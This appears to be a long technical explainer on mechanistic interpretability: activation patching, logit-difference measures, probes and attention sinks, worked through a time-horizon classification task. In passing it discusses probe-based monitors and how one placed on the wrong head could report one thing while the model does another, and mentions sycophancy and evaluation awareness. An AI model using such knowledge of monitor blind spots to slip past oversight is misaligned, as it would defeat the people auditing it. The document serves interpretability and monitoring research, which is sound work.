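# Locating a task in the attention heads and layers of a transformer, and whether attention weights show what causes the output

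## What an attention head computes and what it means to locate a task

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. It consists of a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which work in parallel to copy information from one place in the text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, often locate a task by reporting that a certain head or layer performs it. These claims can range from a loose statistical association to a full account of how the part works, and a full account needs much stronger evidence.

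One example of a task is horizon classification, which means telling whether a text concerns the short or the long term. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, gave this task to seven openly available models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their sentences come in pairs. In one pair, a household should put money into emergency savings "this afternoon" or "in five years". In another, which names no date or duration, the household is "covering seasonal utility costs" or "developing a tax-optimized estate plan". The prompt gives two solved examples (making a cup of coffee is "short", becoming an engineer is "long"), followed by the sentence to classify, and ends with an opening quotation mark so that the next word has to be the label. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, labelled 94.8% of the sentences correctly when they stated the horizon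 and 87.2% when they only implied it. Pythia-12B, an older research model, labelled 62.7% of the stated ones correctly, where guessing gives 50%, so there may be little to locate in that model.

Someone who examines one of the better models might claim that "head 6 in layer 3 does this". This head is a made-up example, but claims of this form are common.

### From a sentence to an answer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

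$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

All the heads in a layer first add their outputs to the residual stream, and then the MLP, which transforms each position separately, adds its own. The equations leave out layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each part uses it. The residual stream does no processing itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, where whatever a component adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

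This layout makes attention heads a natural place to look for the task. The model has to give its answer at the last position, the quotation mark, while "in five years" appears several positions earlier. MLPs cannot move information between positions, so some heads must take part. But the heads that carry the information may only copy it. An MLP may have turned "estate plan" into something like "long-term" before any head copied it, or an MLP at the last position may determine the label afterwards.

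After the final layer the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and from these into probabilities. Gupta and Shenk count as the answer whichever of "short" and "long" has the higher logit. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. For a long-term sentence it is

$$(u_{\text{long}} - u_{\text{short}}) \cdot x_{\text{final}}$$

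where each $u$ is the learned vector that scores one token. Because $x_{\text{final}}$ is a sum of everything that the components added at that position, the logit difference splits into one term per component, if one sets the final rescaling aside. Head 6 in layer 3 has such a term. But the term covers only the head's direct contribution. Dozens of later heads and MLPs also read what this head wrote, and with a head so early in the stack most of its influence may well take that route.

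### One head, step by step

Let $X$ be the matrix of residual stream vectors that reach the head's layer, one row per position. The head has four learned matrices. Three of them turn each row of $X$ into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector:

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V$$

The head then computes

$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \text{weights} \cdot V \cdot W_O$$

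Here $d$ is the length of a query or key vector, often 64 or 128. At the quotation mark, the head computes a score for each position up to and including that one by taking the dot product of the quotation mark's query vector and that position's key vector. A mask excludes later positions. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the attention weights at one position lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Most recent models, as Zhang and colleagues note, also add information about word order at this stage by rotating the query and key vectors according to position. The head then multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. The output projection $W_O$ turns that sum into the head output, a vector of the right size for the residual stream.

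Suppose an attention head can read from only three positions, "household", "savings" and "years", with scores of 2.08, 0 and 0. Exponentiating the scores gives about 8, 1 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that the projected value vectors from these positions, before weighting, would change the logit difference by 0.1, 0 and 3. Then "household" contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and "years" contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so "years" has nearly four times the effect of "household" with an eighth of the weight.

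The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the attention weights, which determine where the head reads, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes when it reads there. Elhage and colleagues call these operations completely separable. To illustrate this, they imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with the weights frozen at those values. In a small model without MLPs, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and only the values and projections remain to be studied. A picture of the attention weights therefore shows where a head reads but not what it writes. Attention sinks are the extreme case, because these positions receive large weights though heads copy little from them.

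Standard transformer code concatenates the weighted sums from all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's weighted sum by its own block of the matrix and adding the results, so the output of a single head is well defined. After the large multiplication, however, every number in the result mixes contributions from all the heads, so taking a slice of it does not isolate any one head.

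### Five levels of claim

Saying that a head "does this" doesn't specify how strong the claim is. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks claims about a head in five levels, from correlation up to a mechanistic role. The levels apply to the invented head as follows.

| Level | The claim about head 6 in layer 3 |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The head puts more weight on time phrases in sentences that the model labels "long". |
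| Decodability | A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the head output, can tell short-term from long-term sentences that were not in its training data. |
| Effect of an intervention | Setting the head output to zero lowers the logit difference, and does so more than zeroing comparable heads. |
| Effect specific to the task | Zeroing the head harms horizon classification much more than it harms other tasks, such as arithmetic. |
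| Mechanism | The head copies the time phrase's meaning to the last position, in a form that later components turn into "short" or "long". |

The lower two levels rest on observation alone, and decodability is easy to overrate. Gupta and Shenk trained probes on the residual stream of all seven models, and in each the best probe separated short from long horizons with about 99% accuracy, even in Pythia-12B, which could barely do the task. Pythia may have had trouble with the prompt rather than the distinction, and where sentences state the horizon, a probe need only recognise phrases such as "today" and "in a decade". But a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce its answer. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments one might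 recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing these by changing something inside the model.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates what one can learn by observing from what one can learn by intervening. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. Being able to decode refusal from a layer does not show that the layer computes it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, one may claim that effect for the prompts and measure tested, but one may not call the layer *the* refusal mechanism or expect the effect to hold for new kinds of prompt. Huang's first two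 levels are observational, and the next two are interventional.

To move from the third level to the fourth, a study must rule out the possibility that its intervention simply disturbs the model. If removing a head harms everything the model does, it will harm horizon classification too. A statistically clear effect does not rule this out. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own decisions, reports that swapping activations (the internal values a model computes on a given input) in Qwen3-8B had an effect that was clearly different from zero but missed the standard for specificity by a factor of ten to a hundred. Huang applies this distinction strictly to the study's own results and places its five selected heads at the third level only.

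A claim about mechanism cannot concern head 6 alone. On Millière and Buckner's account, a mechanistic explanation names the parts, their causal interactions and their organisation. For head 6, it must state which earlier components wrote the information the head reads, what the head does with that information, and which later components use the result. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, proposes a demanding test for part of this, which is to move the head's activation into a prompt that requests a different computation and check whether the original computation transfers with it. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, heads that mattered to a task and carried readable information about it failed this test.

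The levels rank claims by strength, but a head does not have to meet them in order. For example, intervening on a head can have a large effect even when little can be detected in it with a probe.

### Why people want locations, and what a wrong one costs

Gupta and Shenk argue that horizon matters because a request seldom states its time scale. The model has to infer it, and a model that infers it badly may favour quick rewards or put off urgent work. If auditors know where the model represents the inferred horizon, they can read and correct it there. Developers already use model internals in similar audits. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness (awareness of being tested).

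Monitoring a model with probes requires choosing where to read its activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as a way to guard against misuse such as cyberattacks with little extra computation, since the monitored model computes the activations anyway. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that runs probes inside a live service and can stop a request before the next token. Its operator has to specify which layers and token positions to read.

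Methods that edit a stored fact by changing one layer's weights depend even more directly on location, and the evidence on whether location can guide them is discouraging. Causal tracing restores activations piece by piece to find where a model holds a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, causal tracing pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the sentence was worded. Even a stable location need not be the best place to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing scores with editing success across layers in models that fill in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream.

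The strongest evidence against location claims comes from *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025). Wang and Veitch chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads where probes could best tell truthful answers from untruthful ones. Adding a simple "truthful" vector at these heads improved the model's answers far more reliably than adding one at 16 random heads. This difference seemed to show a location, but it almost disappeared when they searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. Random heads then often did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as adjusting heads throughout the model. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Each of five was enough on its own, and the probes had not done well at any of those five.

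This is less of a problem for steering a model, which can be done from many places, than for monitoring it. Wang and Veitch point out that changes in unrelated places can alter the behaviour, so a probe on the "located" heads may miss them. If head 6 in layer 3 merely reflects the horizon and other heads produce the answer, a monitor on head 6 could keep showing "long" while the model answers "short".

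## Choosing the prompts and the measure

To test whether a component such as head 6 in layer 3 causes the model's answer, a researcher changes something inside the model and records how the answer changes. Most such tests need a clean input, on which the model gives the answer being studied, and a corrupted input, which is as similar as possible but produces a different answer. Activation patching runs the model on one of these inputs but replaces a component's output with its output from the run on the other. The two inputs determine what the experiment can find, and which components look important depends on how the researcher measures the change in the answer.

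### Checking that the model can do the task

Patching needs the model to answer both sentences of a pair correctly, so high average accuracy is not quite enough. A model that always answers "long" gets one sentence right in every pair, but swapping activations cannot change an answer that is the same in both runs. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) therefore patch only pairs that the model answers correctly both ways. The task is to identify whether one object in an image is, for instance, to the left or right of another, and the corrupted image swaps the two objects. Each image serves once as clean and once as corrupted, so that heads which merely favour one answer do not rank highly.

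This filter can remove many of the pairs. Llama-3.1-8B mislabels 12.8% of the sentences that only imply a horizon, which removes between 13% and 26% of the pairs, depending on how often two errors fall in the same pair. For Gemma2-2B, which Gupta and Shenk found to be right on 70.4% of these sentences, the filter removes between 30% and 59%. Any result then describes only the remaining pairs, which are probably the easier ones.

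### Pairs that differ in one thing

Patching finds components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from an Italian translation locates where the model handles the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

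In the horizon prompt, the instruction and the two solved examples are the same in both runs. A head that picks up the labels "short" and "long" from those examples has nearly the same output in both, so swapping that output between runs changes little, even if the model could not answer without the head. Finding that head would take a different kind of prompt pair, such as one that exchanges the labels in the examples.

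*Temporal Circuits*, an undated web page with a plan for studying GPT-2 small, pairs "I will plan for retirement" with "I will eat lunch now". The sentences differ in time horizon, but they also differ in topic and only one has a time word, so a head that responds to food could score as well as one that responds to time. A poor match can also keep a method from finding anything useful. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for internal features that are more active on one set of prompts than on another. Its prompts for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were multiple-choice questions. When the comparison set was ordinary web text instead of more such questions, the method had no effect on the behaviour.

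Gupta and Shenk's pairs are much more closely matched. In about 97% of those that state the horizon, deleting the time phrase leaves the same neutral sentence, so whatever patching finds there almost certainly responds to the phrase. But the prescribed list has only 13 phrases, so patching would also pick out a head that merely recognises "week" or "decade".

The pairs that imply the horizon avoid this problem. To separate "covering seasonal utility costs" from "developing a tax-optimized estate plan" by horizon, the model must have learned roughly how long each takes (though "seasonal" comes close to being a time word). Such pairs can be used to locate components that infer a horizon from an activity. However, the two activities in a pair also differ in subject matter. Individual topics average out over thousands of pairs, but anything that long-term activities tend to share, such as more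 technical vocabulary, does not.

It makes sense to run both kinds of pair and compare the results. Gupta and Shenk did this and found largely the same components with both kinds in six of seven models. Most of the disagreement was among attention heads, so researchers who make a claim about a head should say which kind of pair they used.

### Aligning tokens and choosing positions

Patching usually copies a vector from one position in the first run to the same position in the second. "This afternoon" has two words and "in five years" has three, so every position after the phrase is off by one, and the vector from the full stop would be copied to "years". "This week" and "next year" are a safer pair if the model's vocabulary splits them into the same number of tokens. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) and *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning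 Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) both keep the length constant when they corrupt a prompt. Gupta and Shenk's long-term sentences with a stated horizon are on average one word longer than the short-term ones. This difference matters little for a probe at the last position, but it rules out copying position by position in many pairs.

In some tasks, it is hard to swap one detail of the text without affecting anything else. For example, changing a number halfway through a model's written reasoning may disturb the reasoning itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) therefore compares runs with and without reasoning steps, but these runs differ in many ways at once.

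The researcher must also choose where to read the answer and where to intervene. In the horizon prompt, the researcher reads the answer at the final quotation mark. One-token labels are convenient, so Stöhr and colleagues had their models answer "front" instead of "in front of", which takes several tokens. For answers that cannot be shortened, such as long numbers, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and compares the totals.

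Where to intervene depends on word order. A head cannot attend to later positions, so the activations before the first differing token are identical in both runs. Suppose two prompts differ only in the time horizon. In "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings in five years", patching at "household" has no effect because the horizon comes later. If the sentence opens with "In five years", the activations at "household" may carry information about the horizon.

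### Four ways to score the answer

Suppose a patch raises the logit difference, $\Delta$, by 2. If "short" and "long" are the only possible answers, the probability of the right one is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. How much the patch raises this probability depends on the logit difference before the patch, so the same effect can look large on one measure and small on the other.

| Measure | Logit difference rises from 3 to 5 | Logit difference rises from −1 to 1 |
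|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +2 | +2 |
| Probability | 0.953 to 0.993 (+0.04) | 0.27 to 0.73 (+0.46) |
| Log-probability | −0.049 to −0.007 (+0.04) | −1.31 to −0.31 (+1.00) |
| Accuracy | right before and after | wrong, then right |

The component did the same thing in both columns, and only the logit difference shows this. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it the natural unit for a transformer because components add their outputs to the residual stream. A head can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but the resulting change in probability depends on everything else in the sum.

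Accuracy is the least sensitive of the four measures. If three heads each add 1 to a logit difference of 3, removing any one of them leaves 2. The model still answers correctly, so accuracy doesn't show that any of the heads matters. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers the logit difference to the share of flipped answers for judging a patch. Accuracy is better suited to a final check of whether a whole set of components can do the task.

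Probability and log-probability over the full vocabulary can also rise because of a head that doesn't help distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. A head that makes any label more likely after a quotation mark raises "short" and "long" together, so the right answer becomes more probable even though the head carries no information about time. The logit difference between the two labels cancels out this shared increase.

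### Normalised recovery

A logit difference of 2 after patching means little by itself. Researchers usually place it on a scale between the corrupted run and the clean one:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each of the three logit differences (LD) is the clean answer's logit minus the other answer's. For example, suppose "long" leads by 3 on the clean input, a long-term sentence, and "short" leads by 1 on the corrupted input, a short-term sentence. The clean value is then 3 and the corrupted value is −1. If copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run brings the value to 2, the recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect on the difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. *From Approximation to Emergence*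 (2026) points out that values can fall outside this range, because a patch may overshoot or move the difference in the wrong direction.

If the model barely distinguishes the clean and corrupted inputs, the denominator of the recovery score is tiny. With a clean value of 0.1 and a corrupted value of −0.1, a stray shift of 0.1 counts as a recovery of 0.5. Similarly, Stöhr and colleagues set aside some unusually high scores in Gemma3-4B because the model was only guessing whether objects were in front or behind.

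The other problem is that a patch can score as a partial recovery by damaging the model. In the worked example, a patch that leaves the model with no preference between the two answers gives a logit difference of 0 and a recovery of 0.25, although it restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately to see whether the right answer's logit rose or only the wrong answer's fell. They also advise computing several measures, which takes almost no extra computation once the model has run.

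### When a probe supplies the score

*Temporal Circuits* proposes to measure the output of a probe instead of the model's answer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, or blocks, numbered 0 to 11, with 12 heads each. According to the page, a probe at layer 8 detects whether a text is short-term or long-term with about 97% accuracy. The plan is to patch all 144 heads in turn and record how the probe's output after block 8 changes.

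The probe reads activations before blocks 9, 10 and 11, so the 36 heads in those blocks cannot affect its output. A map of the scores would therefore show the horizon computation ending at block 8 regardless of what those heads do.

For the other 108 heads, a high score means that the head changes what the probe reads, which may be something the model never uses. *When and How Long?* (2026) found such a case in language models that work out durations from calendar dates. A probe could recover the day of the year from one layer's activations, but removing the direction the probe used had no effect on the answers. Removing a different, four-dimensional part of the same activations destroyed performance. A head that wrote only along the probe's direction would therefore score high, while a head that supplied what the model actually used could score close to zero.

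A probe's score also makes it easy to skip checking the model's behaviour, a check on which Pythia-12B did badly. The probe may also rely on something simpler than the property it is meant to detect. *What is temporal awareness?*, a page from a research project on time horizons in language models, describes a code-writing test of whether a model plans ahead. Predictions based only on the function's name and inputs were as good as those based on the model's internals.

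Heimersheim and Nanda list probes among the internal measures worth trying. Probes suit the narrower question of which earlier heads write the information that the probe reads. The logit difference is still needed to learn whether the model's answer depends on those heads.

### Zhang and Nanda's comparison and later practice

Much of this advice comes from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the first systematic comparison of these choices. At the time, researchers often corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When they patched groups of neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model recalls facts there. With replaced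 words, the peak was hardly visible.

Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason that adding noise and replacing words can give different results. They used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Some late heads, called Name Movers, copy the name they attend to. On clean sentences, they gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", the weights were 0.26 for the right name and 0.21 for the other, so the noise had disrupted how the heads normally work as well as removing information. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the Name Movers gave a recovery of 1.04 with replaced words but only 0.49 with noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They also found that noise did not always exaggerate the peak, since replacing words gave a sharper one in some arithmetic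 tasks.

Their case against probability is that it can miss heads that push against the right answer. Two heads in GPT-2 small push against the right name. That name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and measuring probability missed one of the two heads. The logit difference has no such floor and revealed both. The results also depended on which words were corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three Name Movers, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every method.

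Work from 2026 mostly follows these recommendations. Stöhr and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda for the logit difference and the recovery score. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, use the logit difference throughout, and *For What Reason?* (2026) uses a normalised version with the answers "able" and "unable". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on counting letters in words, uses probability only to describe the final output and scores its patches by logits because the results are more stable. However, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) and *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) still rank heads by the change in the answer's probability. Both look for heads that promote the answer, so missing heads that oppose it matters less, but the uneven scale of probability is still a problem.

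How much the choice of prompts matters probably varies by task. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four kinds of corruption on a model of protein sequences and found that the choice of corruption changed the number of components selected more than it changed the mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were. The sets of connections they found for rare and common tokens looked different, but each set also worked on the other set's inputs. Two horizon studies that use different sentences and report different heads may therefore have found the same mechanism. Testing each study's heads on the other's sentences would help show whether they had.

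## Reading attention maps, and why a large weight may not matter

Once they have chosen the prompts and the measure, many researchers look first at the attention weights, because the model computes them anyway and they are easy to draw. An attention map is a grid of these weights for one head on one input. Each row is a position that collects information, and each column is a position it can read from. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat these maps as a source of hypotheses that must then be tested with interventions. Researchers have disputed since 2019 how well the weights predict a model's behaviour, but several of the ways the weights mislead follow from the arithmetic of a single head.

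### Making a map and summarising it

Fast software for running language models often doesn't return the attention weights. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how models combine evidence, therefore passed the same text through the model again with a slower method that computes the weights explicitly. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a single prompt yields 1,024 attention maps. Researchers therefore average the maps, and each kind of average loses some detail.

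The most relevant row for horizon classification is the one for the final quotation mark. In a prompt of 100 tokens, this row makes up only 1% of an average over all rows. The average also overstates attention to the start of the prompt, because every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last one. If a head spread its weight evenly over the tokens available at each position, its average weight would be 0.052 on the first of 100 tokens and 0.0001 on the last.

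Averaging attention weights over examples can hide heads that respond only to certain inputs. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the marker that opens every text. Averaged over ordinary sentences, this head would seem to attend only to the marker, as would a head that responds only to "decade". Averaging over heads can also hide a strong pattern. If one of 32 heads gives "years" a weight of 0.9 and the others give it none, the layer's average is 0.028.

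Researchers usually summarise how concentrated a head's weights are by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \log a_j, \qquad \tilde{H} = \frac{H}{\log N}$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $N$ is the number of positions the head can read. The normalised value $\tilde{H}$ is 0 when all the weight falls on one position and 1 when it is spread evenly. Weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 give 0.34. Without the division by $\log N$, attention looks more diffuse on long prompts than on short ones. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that makes predictions from tables. Each head could read 4 positions in one of the datasets and 35 in the other, so the maximum raw entropy was 2.6 times as large in the second.

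It also matters whether entropy is computed before or after averaging. If a head puts all its weight on the third token in one sentence and on the fifth in another, its entropy is 0 both times. Averaging the two maps first gives each token a weight of 0.5, which looks like divided attention. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute the entropy of each sample before averaging, and *Counting on Thinking* does the same for each head. But *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) averages a layer's heads first, so its entropy also rises when the heads attend to different positions.

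Low entropy is often due only to a large weight on the first token. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) reports an average raw entropy of 1.21 for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.61 when the first token is excluded.

A head with concentrated attention may also have little effect on the output. In the first layer of the table model, two of the three heads were almost equally concentrated, with a normalised entropy of about 0.22. Removing one of them changed the prediction more than removing any other head in the model did on that dataset, while removing the other had almost no effect. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to whole layers. It compares where attention changed during fine-tuning with where a fast approximation of activation patching finds important components.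 The important components were in a few layers, but the changes in attention were spread much more evenly, so a researcher who used those changes to locate the task would have far too many layers to consider.

### A head with 90% of its weight on the first token

For example, a head at the final quotation mark might attend to three tokens: the first token of the prompt, "years" from the sentence to classify, and "coffee" from the solved example labeled "short". The third column of the table shows how much each token's value vector would add to the logit difference ("long" minus "short") if that token's attention weight were 1.

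| Token | Weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution | Weight with first token masked | Contribution with first token masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | – | – |
| "years" | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| "coffee" | 0.02 | −1.0 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.149 | 1 | 1.4 |

The token "years" produces the effect with only 8% of the attention, and would be nearly blank on an attention map. The first token would be dark, but its value vector is too small to add much, whatever its weight.

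In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found this pattern throughout BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads give large weights to [SEP], a marker that separates passages. Across nearly 35 million cases, the larger the weight on [SEP], the smaller its projected value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had smaller vectors than rare ones, but about the same weights. In the phrase "in five years", a weight on "in" would therefore probably move less information than an equal weight on "years".

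The last two columns of the table show the effect of masking the first token so that the head can no longer read it. The softmax then divides all the weight between the two remaining tokens, so their weights rise from 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.8 and 0.2. The head now adds 1.4 to the logit difference instead of 0.149, more than nine times as much. Setting the first token's value vector to zero while keeping the weights would have reduced the total only from 0.149 to 0.14.

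So the weight on the first token matters because it leaves less weight for the other tokens, not because of the token's content. Blocking attention to that token (attention knockout) would have a large effect, but removing its content would have almost none. Some researchers drop the first token from the map and rescale the other weights to make the pattern visible. "Years" would then appear at 0.8, as if the head were running at full strength.

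### Why attention sinks form

The first token in this example is an attention sink, and real models have sinks of about this size. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the opening marker in a typical prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average but, by Cunningham and Cirone's measure, supplies only 14% of the attention layers' output.

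The usual explanation for a large weight on the first token is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1. A head with nothing relevant to read must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is visible from every position. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits this explanation to Xiao and colleagues. The apostrophe head in Gemma fits it well. The opening marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head writes very little until its condition is met.

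Barbero and colleagues give another reason why training would favour this arrangement. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and over many layers the positions could become too similar to tell apart, but sinks slow the mixing. They changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker.

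According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a sink begins when a few early MLPs make the vectors of certain tokens extremely large. The residual stream carries these large values through the middle layers. Layer normalization then turns each of these vectors into nearly the same vector whatever the prompt, so their keys are nearly constant too. A sink forms in any head whose queries match those keys better than they match the keys of other tokens. Consistent with this, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the length of the first token's vector and the attention that token receives both jump around layer 2. Attention maps from before and after that layer will therefore look very different for reasons unrelated to the task.

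This mechanism is not universal. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components that produce the sink in GPT-2, but each of them is absent from some models that still have sinks. Sinks are also not always at the first position. In the translation model NLLB-200, their location depends on the type of token. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds them on language tags and punctuation, and recommends filtering out both before any analysis that uses the weights. The horizon prompt has plenty of punctuation, so dropping only its first token may not be enough.

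In the three-token example, the sink adds almost nothing to the head's total because its value is close to zero. Cunningham and Cirone found that real sinks also counteract the other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, which mostly share a direction. As they shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero, leaving the weights unchanged, the model's predictions of text became steadily worse. Their explanation is that many small weights on irrelevant tokens add up to an unwanted contribution, which the sink cancels. In the example, the sink's weight is 0.90, so even a small opposing value matters. Changing the first token's value from 0.01 to −0.05 would lower the head's total from 0.149 to 0.095.

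### Positions that mix several words

Attention maps are labelled with words, but beyond the first layer a head's inputs are vectors that already contain information from other positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated this mixing in BERT from how much each position's vector changes when each input token is altered slightly. After the first layer, a position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total effect. This share fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer, where some other token had a larger share at about 30% of positions.

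Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original word from the last layer's vectors 93% of the time. So a position can keep a recognisable trace of its word even when most of its content comes from elsewhere.

In a model such as Llama, where information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, the full stop after "in five years" can carry information about the time horizon. A head in layer 20 might put most of its attention weight on that full stop and none on "years", and still copy exactly what the time phrase contributed. Someone reading the attention map would probably dismiss the full stop as an attention sink. Checking its value vector would help, since a sink usually has a small one.

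### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that many sets of weights can produce the same head output. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions. With 128 tokens, a head computes 128 weights for each token. Keeping the output fixed puts at most 64 constraints on those weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds one more. That leaves at least 63 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the output. Softmax weights are always above zero, so small shifts in these directions still give valid weights.

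A simpler version of the problem appears in the three-token example, where weights of 0.600, 0.181 and 0.219 would also add 0.149 to the logit difference, but the map would then show more attention on "coffee" than on "years".

The proof guarantees alternative sets of weights only for prompts at least two tokens longer than the size of the value vector, or at least 130 tokens for a head of size 128. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof also ignores how the head produces its weights. The queries and keys may be unable to produce some of the alternatives, and the range they can produce depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. The model does compute one particular set of weights on any given input, and the proof only rules out inferring that this set was necessary for the output.

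Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and mapping only the rest, which they call effective attention. In BERT, this removed a peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers. However, the corrected values can be negative, so they are no longer probabilities. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose values are still probabilities.

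### Correcting for the value vectors

The simplest correction is value-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the projected value vector:

$$\| a_j \, v_j W_O \|$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on a German-to-English translation model by matching each English word to the German word with the highest score. The error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with plain weights and 25.0% with value-weighted ones.

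Length does not include direction, however. "Years" and "coffee" push the answer opposite ways in the example, and value-weighted attention counts both as positive. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights take direction into account by measuring how far each token's vector points along the combined output $o$:

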